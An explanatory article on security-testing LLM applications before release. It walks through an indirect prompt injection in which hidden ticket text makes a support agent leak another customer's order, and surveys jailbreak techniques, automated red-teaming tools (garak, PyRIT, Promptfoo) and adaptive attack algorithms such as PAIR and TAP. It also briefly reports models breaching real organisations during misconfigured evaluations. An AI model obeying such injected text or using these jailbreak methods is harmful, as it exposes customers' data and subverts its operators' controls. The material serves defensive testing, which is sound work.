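# Security testing of LLM applications before release, and how it differs from monitoring them in production

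## What an LLM application exposes to attack, and the four kinds of check applied to it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent that answers customers and changes records for them. Developers check the security of these products both before and after release. Before release, they or hired specialists attack the product, by hand or with automated scanners, and fix the weaknesses they find. After release, monitoring tools record how the product handles real traffic and score the results. Some companies sell both kinds of tool and describe them in similar terms, but staged attacks and logs of real use reveal different faults.

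### The parts of an application, and one way in

An application surrounds its model with other software. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions on the model's job and rules. Retrieval searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Tools are functions, such as a database lookup or an email service, that ordinary code runs when the model requests them. Memory keeps notes from one session for later ones. Filters inspect incoming or outgoing text.

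For example, an online shop might have a support agent that reads help articles, customers' tickets and order records, and can issue refunds and send email. Instructions hidden in a ticket can make this agent fetch another customer's order. An attacker opens a ticket about a late parcel and adds, in white type below the signature, a line telling the agent to look up order 48213 and put the details in its answer. The application combines the system prompt, the ticket, a few help articles and the tool descriptions into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with a request to look up order 48213. The order tool runs under an account that can read every order in the shop, and it never checks that the order belongs to the ticket's sender, so it returns the record. The model then writes an email containing the other customer's name, address and purchases, and the email tool sends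 it. A filter that scans outgoing mail for card numbers would not block this email, since names and addresses are normal in a shop's email.

The attack works because the model receives the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and earlier conversation as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of words. Nothing enforces a boundary between trusted and untrusted text in that sequence, as Respan (2026), a company that sells both red-teaming and monitoring, explains. If the agent saves part of the ticket to memory, the instruction can return in every later session that reads that memory.

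Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with the parameterized query, which passes the command and the user's value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted in a ReversingLabs article on LLM risks, points out that the model's input has no equivalent, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Developers do label the parts of the input, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt priority, but the model has only learned this as a tendency, and a cleverly worded ticket can override it.

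### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Security researchers call the attack on the shop a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model as a user, and indirect when it arrives in something the model reads while working, such as a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. The ticket is an indirect injection because the agent receives it as a record to deal with.

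OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks, includes scenarios for both direct and indirect injection. In the direct scenario, an attacker tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. In the indirect one, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the model insert an image that links to an outside address. Loading the image can send the private conversation to the attacker.

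A jailbreak aims instead to get a model to produce what its rules forbid. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one that testers at Microsoft used on a model that reads images as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers laid malicious instructions over a picture. They also found that the larger of Microsoft's Phi-3 models generally followed users' instructions better, and they warn that this may make a model easier to jailbreak.

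Attackers can combine jailbreaks with injections, and testers often send both in one run. The distinction still matters for the shop because its agent's job includes looking up orders. Even a model that refused every request for a weapon recipe could reveal a stranger's address.

### The OWASP list for 2026

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. Many auditors and corporate buyers treat its ranked lists as a baseline. It released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

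| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it could mean for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A ticket redirects the agent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A customer's address reaches a stranger, in a reply or in a log |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The order tool can read every order; refunds need no approval |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A downloaded model differs from what its publisher claimed |
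| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false text in training data or help articles |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One ticket sets off hundreds of costly operations |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The agent invents a refund rule and pays out on it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | A customer extracts internal refund rules or tool descriptions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Document search returns passages from someone else's tickets |
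| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A staff web page runs code that the model wrote into a reply |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and built classifiers to sort them. The classifiers identified 6,639 records, about 86%, with enough detail to sort. ReversingLabs reported these figures from Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair; OWASP's own announcement mentions only thousands of incidents. The practitioners' vote carried three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this weighting because they feared that one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of people who work on these systems.

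That weighting put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database and the count understates the danger.

This is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it. The number would also be low if successful injections were rare, if victims never noticed them, or if databases filed them under their consequences. The attack on the shop, for example, involves the top three entries in the table, and a clerk who had to choose one heading might well record it as a data leak. The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's own remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are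 learning to detect them. Both can be true if the successful defences lie outside the model, in permissions and approvals that limit the damage a manipulated model can do. Prompt injection therefore ranks first because of expert judgement and the argument about a single stream of text. Not all the experts are disinterested, since OWASP (2026) lists companies that sell AI security products among the project's sponsors, so the new check against incidents is welcome.

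The disagreement over misinformation ran the other way. Voters placed it near the bottom and the incident data placed it near the top, and it ended seventh. This was the widest gap on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis. A wrong answer does more harm once software acts on it. If the shop's agent misreads the refund policy, it may pay out money before anyone sees the mistake, even with no attacker involved.

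OWASP now distinguishes between a model that is one component of an application and a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. Its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers models that act. A support agent that issues refunds and sends email falls under both this list and the Top 10 for LLM Applications.

The project's main advice is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. For the shop, this means an order tool that returns only orders belonging to the ticket's sender. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that what a model has permission to reach can follow a fixed rule, even though its behaviour is probabilistic.

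### Four kinds of check

Four kinds of check could help the shop's developers learn that their order tool lacks such a rule. They differ in what they take as input and when they run.

| Check | What it takes in | When it runs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality evaluation | Ordinary requests, with an agreed standard for a good answer | Before release and after each change | Scores for correctness and usefulness |
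| Security testing | Hostile inputs designed to cause harm | Before release and at intervals afterwards | Attacks that worked, with evidence |
| Observability (monitoring) | Whatever real users and documents send | Continuously after release | Records, scores and alerts |
| Guardrails | Each live input, output or tool call | During the request | A decision to pass, alter or block |

A quality evaluation would miss the fault. It might run the agent on five hundred past tickets and measure how often the agent quotes the right return period or finds the right help article. Ordinary tickets contain no hidden instructions, so the agent could answer all five hundred correctly and still give away order 48213 to the next person who hides instructions in white type. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a public guide, treats this kind of validation as separate from simulated attack, but gives it one security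 use, which is to reveal that poisoned data has permanently altered a model's behaviour.

Security testing supplies the hostile tickets. An automated scan sends many attacks and lists the ones that succeeded, while human red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) can also look for harms that nobody has catalogued. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that this distinguishes red-teaming from a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that can only measure harms people already recognise. In one operation, they wanted to know whether a model could defraud people by conversation. No existing question set could answer that, so they jailbroke the model, gave it persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software, producing a working demonstration of an automated scammer.

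Observability covers only the requests the application receives. For each request, the monitoring tool keeps a trace, a record of the model calls, retrievals and tool calls that the request set off. If an attacker has sent the malicious ticket, the trace can show that the application looked up someone else's order. A person or a scoring rule still has to notice that the order and the ticket belong to different people, and the email may have been sent by then. If no attacker has tried, months of traces may contain no sign of the fault.

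A guardrail sits in the path of the request and can stop it. The shop could place one in front of the order tool to compare the two customers and refuse the lookup if they differ. Filters are guardrails too. Guardrails protect the application, but a security test should also attack them.

Vendors do not always name their products according to these distinctions. A language model can grade answers in a quality evaluation, in a security test or on live traces, and a vendor may call all three "evaluation". The source of the inputs is a safer guide than the name. If nobody wrote the inputs to cause harm, the product is not doing security testing, even if it displays security scores.

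Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that checks before release can do much for agents. He told ReversingLabs that people can inspect and approve conventional software because it is fixed, whereas an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, and nobody can approve behaviour that does not exist yet. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and correcting them. His objection is strong against any claim that a model will always refuse a certain ticket, but much weaker against a test of the order tool, which is ordinary code that either checks who owns an order or does not. Fast feedback also begins only after a failure, and in the shop's case a customer's address would already have reached a stranger.

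### Testing the model or testing the application

The meaning of a security test's result depends on what the testers attack. Some testers send attacks directly to the model, without the system prompt, documents, tools and filters that surround it in the product, while others attack the whole application through the same interface as its users.

Testing the bare model cannot reveal the shop's fault. Given the text of the malicious ticket but no order tool, the model might refuse or invent an order, and neither response shows whether the real agent can read a stranger's record. Testing the bare model can also produce false alarms, because a product's filters may catch a jailbreak that succeeds against the model alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who have tested both models and complete systems, warn that attacks aimed only at models may not work on the product. They add that testers who ignore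 databases, input filters and other conventional parts will probably miss exploitable weaknesses.

One of their operations shows how much an attack can depend on those parts. The testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to get the application to write a script that called those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data. They wrote the injections by hand, without elaborate mathematics. The operation would have failed at the first step on a bare model, which has no internal functions to find.

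In its testing guide, OWASP therefore tells testers to send attacks through the system's interface, so that they pass through the filters, and to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For indirect injection, the attack text should travel by the same route as untrusted data. At the shop, a tester would submit a ticket and let the agent pick it up, because pasting the text into a chat window would skip the steps that import and filter tickets. The tester should also check for effects beyond the reply, because looking up the wrong order is a failure even if the email that follows looks harmless. Because a model's output varies, the tester should repeat each attack and report how often it works.

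OWASP also recommends some tests that leave the model out. A tester can send a crafted request directly to the layer that controls access to a tool, or query the document index with different customers' credentials. If the index returns passages that a customer has no right to see, the index fails the test, even if the model later does not use them. The easiest test for the shop may be to request order 48213 on behalf of a customer who did not place it, which would expose the missing check. Testing whether a hidden instruction can get the model to make that request still requires the malicious ticket and the complete agent.

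Testing a bare model is still useful when a developer is choosing between models or wants to know how readily one produces forbidden content. But the results describe only one component of an application. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model used both as a creative writing assistant and to summarise patient records. The same weakness could do far more damage in the hospital, but the model alone would get the same score in both settings.

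## How an automated scan runs, from target to report

Testing the shop's agent by hand is slow because a tester has to try many wordings of an attack and repeat each one. Automated scans do this repetitive work. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a February 2026 walkthrough from the security consultancy NVISO, describes a scan that uses three language models. One writes the attacks, the target answers them, and a grader decides whether each answer breaks a rule.

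The open-source programs garak (led by researchers at NVIDIA), PyRIT (from Microsoft) and Promptfoo (now part of OpenAI) follow roughly the same sequence but use different names for its parts.

| Part of the scan | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the application | Generator | Target | Target |
| Source of the attacks | Probe | Dataset | Plugin |
| Changes to an attack before sending | Buff | Converter | Strategy |
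| Control of an attack over several turns | Probe | Attack | Strategy |
| Verdict on a reply | Detector | Scorer | Grader |

### Connecting to the application

A scan starts with the target's address, a login, and a rule for extracting the reply from the server's response. The scanner uses these to build a function that sends text to the target and returns its reply. In garak, the generator does this job and also handles authentication and the waits between retries, according to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, so the rest of the program deals only with prompts and responses. Promptfoo supports more than 30 kinds of target, and Promptfoo's *Architecture* lists web endpoints, bare models and real browsers among them. A single setting can determine whether the scan tests a model or an application. In Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, that setting can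 hold the address of a bare model or of a model with its guardrails.

The shop's agent replies by email, not in a chat window, so the scanner has to connect through a script that opens a ticket, waits for the agent and returns the email. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* sets no limit on the requests such a script may make or the actions it may take, and in one of its examples the script fills in a search box in a browser.

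Another of those examples shows how this step can fail without anyone noticing. The sample script looks for a field called "response" in the server's answer and returns "No response received" if the field is missing. If the shop's developers copied the script but their server used a different field name, the script would return that message for every attack. A grader looking for leaked orders would find none, and the team would get a clean report even though none of the application's actual replies had been graded.

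Some tools separate failed connections from failed attacks. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, counts errors separately from breaches and blocks. Its *Reading the report* lists the causes of errors as a crashed target, expired credentials and an attacker model that refuses its role. garak leaves outputs that it cannot score out of its totals. Neither precaution catches the wrong field name, because the scanner still receives ordinary text. The developers can catch it by sending one harmless ticket and reading what comes back, then running one attack against a deliberately weakened copy of the application. If the scan misses that attack, they can't rely on its other results.

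### Stating what the application must never do

The agent should read out a delivery address when the order's owner asks for it and refuse when anyone else does. The scanner needs that rule in writing. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak*, the paper that introduced the tool, that what counts as an attack depends on what the application's builder intended, so somebody has to state that intention explicitly.

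In Promptfoo, the tester writes a description of the application, called the purpose. The sample for a healthcare assistant lists its features, the records it can reach, the records it must not reach, its kinds of user, and realistic patient and prescription numbers. The attack-writing model and the grader both work from this text, so if it omits a rule, no attack targets that rule and the grader doesn't mark violations of it. Testers can also add custom policies, each with one rule and its own attacks. Two of Promptfoo's example policies would suit the shop without changes. One forbids disclosing another customer's order, ticket or profile, and the other forbids refunds outside the return window unless a manager has approved an exception.

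A tester can also define contexts, such as a signed-in customer and an administrator, each with its own purpose. In Promptfoo, a context's purpose replaces the general purpose instead of adding to it. If a team lists every prohibition in the general purpose and gives the administrator context only a single line about privileges, the administrator tests will run without any of those prohibitions.

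### Choosing and sending the attacks

After writing down the rules, the tester picks the weaknesses to look for. Promptfoo offers about a hundred plugins, for weaknesses ranging from hate speech and political opinions to unauthorised data access, and each plugin generates five tests by default. Presets select the plugins that match a published list such as OWASP's. The defaults need checking because they can omit the tests that matter most to an application. For example, garak's probe for agents that use tools runs only if the tester names it.

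The scanner then sends the attacks, either unchanged or altered. A strategy may encode the text in Base64 or Morse code, or spread the request over several turns of conversation. Promptfoo says its program can also work in a loop. It requests an attack, sends it to the target and evaluates the reply. If the attack fails, the program creates a follow-up using the earlier attempts as context, and it continues until an attack works or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. Because the search stops at the first success, the report shows that a weakness exists but not how many other ways there are to reach it.

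This step often fails on the attacker's side. The attack-writing model may refuse to write attacks, and Promptfoo warns that some providers, naming Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases. Promptfoo also drops altered versions of attacks that exceed a limit on message length. This is sensible if the real ticket form has the same limit, but if the tester set a lower one, the scan omits attacks that a real customer could send.

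By default, Promptfoo sends a description of the application off the tester's machine to generate attacks, and follow-up attacks can include material from earlier replies. Promptfoo describes this default in two ways, as a call to OpenAI under the tester's own key and as a request to Promptfoo's remote service. A setting keeps attack generation local, but Promptfoo warns that most models then write poor attacks. The warning is plausible, but it comes from the company that runs the remote service.

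### From replies to a ranked report

Next, the scanner evaluates the replies. According to garak's account of a run, each probe lists the detectors that suit it, and several detectors can examine the same replies. In the worked example in garak's *Reading the results*, a keyword detector for profanity passes 17 of 20 replies, a failure rate of 15%. Another detector may give a different rate for the same replies, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows which detector produced it. Detectors and graders make mistakes, so a person should read at least a sample of the transcripts.

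garak produces a log of every attempt, a shorter "hit log" of the successful attacks, and a summary page. The summary gives each result a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on two scales, one absolute and one relative to a set of recently tested systems. When garak combines grades it keeps the lowest, so that one serious failure does not disappear into an average, as garak's *Reporting* explains. The relative grade helps a developer who is choosing between models. It does little for the shop, which cannot give away customers' addresses even if comparable systems do so more often.

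Promptfoo rates each finding as critical, high, medium or low based on the plugin that generated the attack. An attack that extracted a full customer record would get the same rating as one that only confirmed an order's existence if the same plugin generated both. The tester can override the default, and for an agent with tools it makes sense to set the level by what the tool can do. For example, the rule about refunds matters more if the refund tool has no upper limit.

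After the developers fix a fault, they run the scan again. Promptfoo's Retry strategy adds earlier failures to the new run, and testers can tag each run with the version of the code. The new run also needs fresh attacks, because a sentence added to the system prompt may block only the old wordings and leave the order tool just as vulnerable to other wordings.

### Three designs for different users

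garak began as a scanner for models. Derczynski and colleagues took the idea from Nmap, a program that finds the computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. In their 2024 version each probe looked for one kind of weakness, and a run could send thousands of prompts. Most probes worked through a fixed list, which the paper concedes makes an audit brittle, although one early probe used a second model that adapted its attacks to the replies. Some detectors simply searched for telltale words. If a reply contained "successfully jailbroken", the attack counted as a success.

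The developers have since added a probe called Agent Breaker for applications with tools. According to garak's reference pages, it reads the agent's purpose and tools from a file, and if the file lists no tools, it prompts the agent to list them. An attacking model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes an attack to exploit it. By default, the probe makes up to five attempts per tool, each in a new conversation and drawing on earlier failures. A judging model classifies each attack as a success or failure based on the agent's reply. If the agent reveals its tools when prompted, this is arguably already a fault. Promptfoo has a plugin that tests for this disclosure, and OWASP's 2026 list covers it under hidden context exposure.

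garak's developers are also building a baseline check. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a way to test whether a target shows some behaviour without any attack technique. If a model gives out product keys on a plain request, then a role-play that also obtains them is no evidence that role-play works. The developers called the feature experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

Microsoft built PyRIT for its own red-teamers, who assemble attacks from interchangeable parts. Datasets supply the prompts. Converters change their form, for instance by turning a prompt into a Word document or laying the text over an image, and testers can stack several converters. A component called an attack (an orchestrator in earlier versions) controls the sequence, and a memory database stores the conversations and scores. According to Microsoft's documentation, the target can be a model or something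 else, such as a storage account whose files the application reads later. A tester would use such a target to plant a false help article at the shop, then send a ticket that makes the agent retrieve it.

This flexibility leaves testers to build parts of the pipeline themselves. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes a command that runs packaged scenarios, including jailbreaks, data leakage and scams. Microsoft has also built PyRIT into a red-teaming service on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. But *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, counts more than 50 datasets and 70 converters in PyRIT and still calls it a toolkit, not a pipeline. vsriramdas had to add the mapping to OWASP's list and the rule that blocks a release.

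The gap is larger for agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT "does not natively model agent state, authorization, or tool execution". When a PyRIT test has an agent switch from clerk to administrator, both roles exist only as words in the prompts. Such a test can show that the model treats a customer who claims to be a manager as one. To learn whether the order tool then returns another customer's record, the tester has to connect the complete application and collect the tool's log separately. According to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, PyRIT reached version 1.0 the month after this evaluation, so details may have changed.

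Promptfoo generates attacks to suit the application's purpose, which makes it the most direct way to scan the shop's agent. It also has named tests for access control. But the tester's description of that purpose limits how relevant the attacks can be, and the model that generates them limits how inventive they can be.

### Scanning the support agent

NVISO's consultant tried these access-control tests on a deliberately vulnerable chatbot whose fault was much like the shop's. The chatbot had tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending email, all of which returned invented data. An administrator was allowed to use all three, but a test user was allowed to use only the weather tool. The application enforced this by adding a note about the user's role to each message and relying on the model to follow it, with no check in the code.

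The consultant used three Promptfoo plugins, which ask different questions about permission:

- Function-level authorization: may this user perform this action at all? At the shop, a customer might claim to work in the fraud department and ask the agent to approve a refund.
- Object-level authorization: may this user perform the action on this particular record? Order 48213 falls here.
- Role-based access control: does the application keep to the permissions that it assigns to customers, clerks and managers?

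The attacks mostly rely on urgency and claims of authority. In Promptfoo's *BOLA (Broken Object Level Authorization) Plugin*, someone posing as a service representative asks for a customer's order history and payment details to settle an urgent refund. In Promptfoo's *Broken Function Level Authorization (BFLA) Plugin*, an intern asks for a salary increase for an employee. Human staff receive such requests too, but at the shop the model's judgement is the only barrier. Promptfoo's *OWASP API Top 10* warns more generally that ordinary authorization may not account for access through a model.

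In NVISO's first run, 93.33% of the tests passed. The consultant read the replies, found a successful attack that the grader had missed, and corrected the figure to 86.66%. These percentages fit fifteen tests, which is what three plugins produce at Promptfoo's default of five each, so two attacks succeeded. With a strategy that rewrites failed attacks, the pass rate fell to 73.3%, or four successful attacks if the suite stayed the same size. NVISO calls this a 10% increase in breaks, but its figures show an increase of about 13 percentage points. A change from two successful attacks to four in fifteen tests could easily be chance. The run does establish that the fault exists, because one successful attack is enough to show that.

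A scan of the shop's agent could look like this, in simplified form:

```
target:    script that files a ticket, waits for the agent, and returns
           the email together with the log of tool calls

contexts:  Ana, a signed-in customer who owns order 90001
           a visitor with no account and no orders
           (each context repeats the rules below in full)

rules:     never reveal or change another customer's order or profile
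           never refund outside the return window without a manager's code

attacks:   function-level, object-level and role-based access, 10 each
           one custom policy for each rule, 10 each

delivery:  half as the ticket's open request,
           half hidden below the signature of an ordinary ticket

runs:      first without variation, then with rewriting of failed attacks
```

This makes five groups of ten attacks in two contexts, or a hundred tickets in the first run. The second run could need many more, since NVISO cites an average of 16.2 tries for each success with one such technique against GPT-4o. The shop's agent may be easier or harder to manipulate, but at that rate a hundred attacks would become about 1,600 tickets, and the developers would pay for every model call. Another reason to do the cheaper run first is that the agent may hand over order 90002 simply because Ana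 asks for it. The developers could then fix the order tool before they spend anything on testing clever wording.

The delivery line matters because the access-control plugins generate requests that a person would make openly. The script places half of these requests where the instruction was hidden in the malicious ticket, so that the scan also tests for indirect injection.

The script also returns the log of tool calls. Promptfoo's criteria for object-level tests are whether the agent's output refuses the request and whether it reveals that a record exists. By those criteria alone, an agent that looked up the wrong record and then sent a harmless email would pass. The developers can rely less on the grader by giving each invented customer a unique street name. If Carl's street appears in a tool result or an email while the script is acting as Ana, a plain text search proves the leak. Promptfoo's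 tests for coding agents similarly plant marked files outside the folder in which the agent may work.

Ana should also ask for her own order a few times. A refusal passes most of these tests, so an agent that refused everyone would get an excellent security score.

### What a finding should contain

Promptfoo's findings give the type of vulnerability, its severity, the way the attack arrived and steps for fixing it. This is enough to decide who should deal with the problem, but an engineer who has to reproduce it needs more. For the shop, a useful record might look like this:

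| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | A customer may see only her own orders |
| Identity | Test customer Ana, owner of order 90001 |
| Attack as delivered | The full ticket with its hidden line, sent through the web form |
| What the application did | The agent called the order tool for 90002, received the record and emailed it to Ana |
| Proof | Carl's street name in the tool result and in the email |
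| Verdict | Text search found the street name; the grader agreed and gave its reason |
| Frequency | 3 successes in 10 identical attempts |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, tool definitions, filters, help articles and code |

One of NVISO's examples shows why the record should include tool calls. The attack prompt requested a file of airline contract rates, and the chatbot replied with what it presented as the file's content, but the text described booking procedures and contained no rates. The grader counted the attack as a success because the chatbot claimed to have retrieved the file. The chatbot's document tool returned invented data when called, so it may well have run, but the model could also have made up the same reply without calling any tool. An engineer would fix the tool's permissions if the tool ran, and the model's tendency to invent content if it didn't.

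When the engineer checks the repair, it matters how often the attack originally worked and on which version of the model. Derczynski and colleagues note that providers update models while people are using them, sometimes from one day to the next. If the attack worked three times in ten on Monday and fails once on Tuesday, the fix may have worked, the provider may have changed the model, or the attempt may have been one of the seven in ten that would have failed anyway. The engineer can avoid this uncertainty by sending the request directly to the order tool, without the model, because a repaired tool refuses Ana's request for Carl's order every time.

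### Scanners that do not attack the model

A static scanner reads source code and configuration without running the application. It may trace data from where it enters a program to where it could do damage, and warn, for example, that a web page displays the model's output as executable code. It can also find passwords left in a prompt file. Datadog, whose main business is monitoring, sells a static analyser in its Code Security product. Promptfoo added code scanning in November 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, so a "scan" from one vendor may mean either reading the code or testing the running application.

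Static scanning is quick and covers code that no test runs. It could flag the account that lets the shop's order tool read every record. The missing ownership check is harder to detect, because a function that takes an order number and returns the order would be correct in a warehouse program. Someone has to give the scanner a rule that, at this shop, the order must belong to the ticket's sender. Reading the code also can't establish how often a hidden line in a ticket causes the model to request the wrong order, since the model learned that behaviour in training.

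Infrastructure scanners examine the software around the model, such as the servers that run it, the database that stores its documents and the servers that offer it tools. They identify each program and its version, compare them with public lists of known flaws, and look for services that anyone can reach without a password. A scanner for tool servers may also read the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions, since these become part of the model's input. Such a scan might show that the shop's document database needs an urgent update. It would not find the fault in the order tool, because the shop's developers wrote that tool themselves and the fault is on no public list.

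### Why the test needs its own copy

A successful attack on an application with working tools does real damage. If the shop scanned its live agent, a successful attack would email a real customer's address or pay out a real refund, and a scan may make hundreds of attempts. The leaked address would also end up in the scanner's logs and possibly with the outside services that write the attacks and grade the replies. The copy should therefore contain only invented customers and orders, and its email tool should deliver to a mailbox the testers control.

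Its credentials should work only inside the copy. Within the copy, they should carry the same permissions as in production, as OWASP advises, so the order tool should be able to read every invented order, just as the live tool can read every real one. If a cautious engineer restricted the test account to Ana's orders, the fault would disappear from the copy but remain in the product. The scanner's own keys also need protection. Cloud Security Alliance's testers kept theirs in environment variables and a key vault, ran PyRIT in a container and encrypted its record of the conversations.

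Network limits guard against mistakes in the set-up. Promptfoo's *Getting started* points out that its scanner runs on the tester's computer and can attack any address that computer can reach. A configuration error could therefore send a hundred attacks to the live shop or a supplier's system. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells users of its own service to submit only what they own or have express permission to test. A firewall can help enforce the same rule by allowing connections only to the copy, the model provider and the attack-writing service. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. Unlike a scan of a support agent, those evaluations tested hacking skills, but an agent with email and other working tools can also affect outsiders if nothing confines it.

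The testers should restore the copy to its original state between attacks, or at least between groups of them. An instruction that one attack plants in the agent's memory can influence the next fifty tickets. The report would then list fifty failures with one cause, and an engineer who replayed any of the later tickets on a clean copy might see nothing wrong.

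## How attacks are chosen, generated and adapted to an application

To create the hundred tickets in the shop's scan, a scanner can take attacks from a list, change the form of known attacks, have a model revise each failed attempt, or lead up to a forbidden request over several messages. The cost rises in roughly that order, because a scanner that responds to the target's replies has to send more messages and use more models.

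### Fixed lists

With a fixed list, the scanner sends each stored attack and records the reply, but does not use the replies to choose or change later attacks. Each attempt takes one call to the target, so it is practical for a team to run the list after every change. Because the inputs stay the same, a difference between two runs must come from the application, its model or chance.

A list of known jailbreaks is less useful because everyone else can read it too. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, point out that input filters can stop a single-message jailbreak once people know about it, because its text often contains recognisable malicious content. Lists still cover what many attackers will copy and paste, because hand-written jailbreaks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observe, circulate widely on online forums.

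In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tested ten of the most successful templates from a public collection, each of which can carry any harmful request. The templates worked 56% of the time on average against Vicuna, a small open model, but only 3% of the time against GPT-4. An adaptive method broke the same GPT-4 model on 48% of the requests. Those models are long out of date, but the gap between 3% and 48% is a good reason not to treat a low success rate from a fixed list of attacks as evidence of resistance.

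A public list also contains no attacks on the shop's own rules about orders and refunds.

### Changing the form of an attack

Testers can transform an attack by encoding it in Base64, translating it or putting it inside a role-play. They try many transformations because model makers do most of their safety training on ordinary English, so a model may accept a request in one form that it refuses in another. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a tool with more than 450 transformations. Some use plain code, which is fast and gives the same output every time. Others, such as translation, need a language model, which costs more and gives varying output but produces more natural text.

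Writing a hundred attacks in ten forms each produces a thousand tickets, many of which may be useless. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read Base64, in which case attacks encoded that way test nothing. They also found that translating attacks helped less than one might expect against Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, whose refusals carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch even though their safety training was only in English. Whether refusals carry over as well to languages with less training data is still an open question.

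When Dheekonda and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout, attacks encoded in Base64 succeeded 75% of the time, attacks with no transformation 80%, and role-play attacks 100%. Every case also used an adaptive attack, so these figures don't isolate each transformation's effect, but they do show why a scan should include the unaltered attack for comparison. It also takes little effort to ask the target to decode a harmless sentence before sending it a thousand encoded attacks.

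Transformations change only the form of a request. If nobody wrote an attack on the refund tool, generating 450 versions of the other attacks won't produce one.

### Letting a model revise its attempts

Chao's adaptive method is called PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It needs only the ability to send the target text and read its replies:

1. An attacking model receives a goal and writes a prompt.
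2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the answer fulfils the goal.
4. If it doesn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes another prompt.

Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these loops side by side, with at most three attempts in each, so each goal took at most 90 prompts. Many short searches generally worked better than a few long ones. The loops started from different kinds of persuasion (logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play). On Vicuna, PAIR needed about ten prompts per success. GCG, an older method that uses the model's internal weights to search for effective strings of characters, needed about 256,000.

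PAIR broke Llama-2 on only 4% of requests and Claude 2 on none. Such low rates could mean that the target is strong or that the attacking model is weak. The shop's developers could help tell which by running the same attacking model against a copy of the target with its defences removed. If the attacks fail there too, the attacking model is too weak.

TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, extends the idea. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, describe each round as follows:

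1. The attacking model writes several revisions of every attempt it has kept.
2. An evaluating model discards revisions that no longer ask for the original goal.
3. The scanner sends the rest to the target, and the evaluating model scores the answers. A full success ends the search.
4. Otherwise the program keeps the highest-scoring attempts and starts another round.

The TAP researchers used four revisions per attempt, kept up to ten attempts and allowed ten rounds. These settings permit more than 300 prompts for one goal, but most searches ended much sooner. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of goals and sent 22.5 prompts on average. When the researchers removed the branching, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search until it used more prompts than the full method. Without the discarding step, success was 72% and the average rose to 55.4 prompts.

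Discarding irrelevant attempts helps the search succeed because the program keeps only ten attempts per round, and irrelevant ones can push out useful ones. At the shop, an attacking model that is supposed to obtain Carl's address might start asking for the address of the returns warehouse instead. The agent would answer, and the search would continue in the wrong direction.

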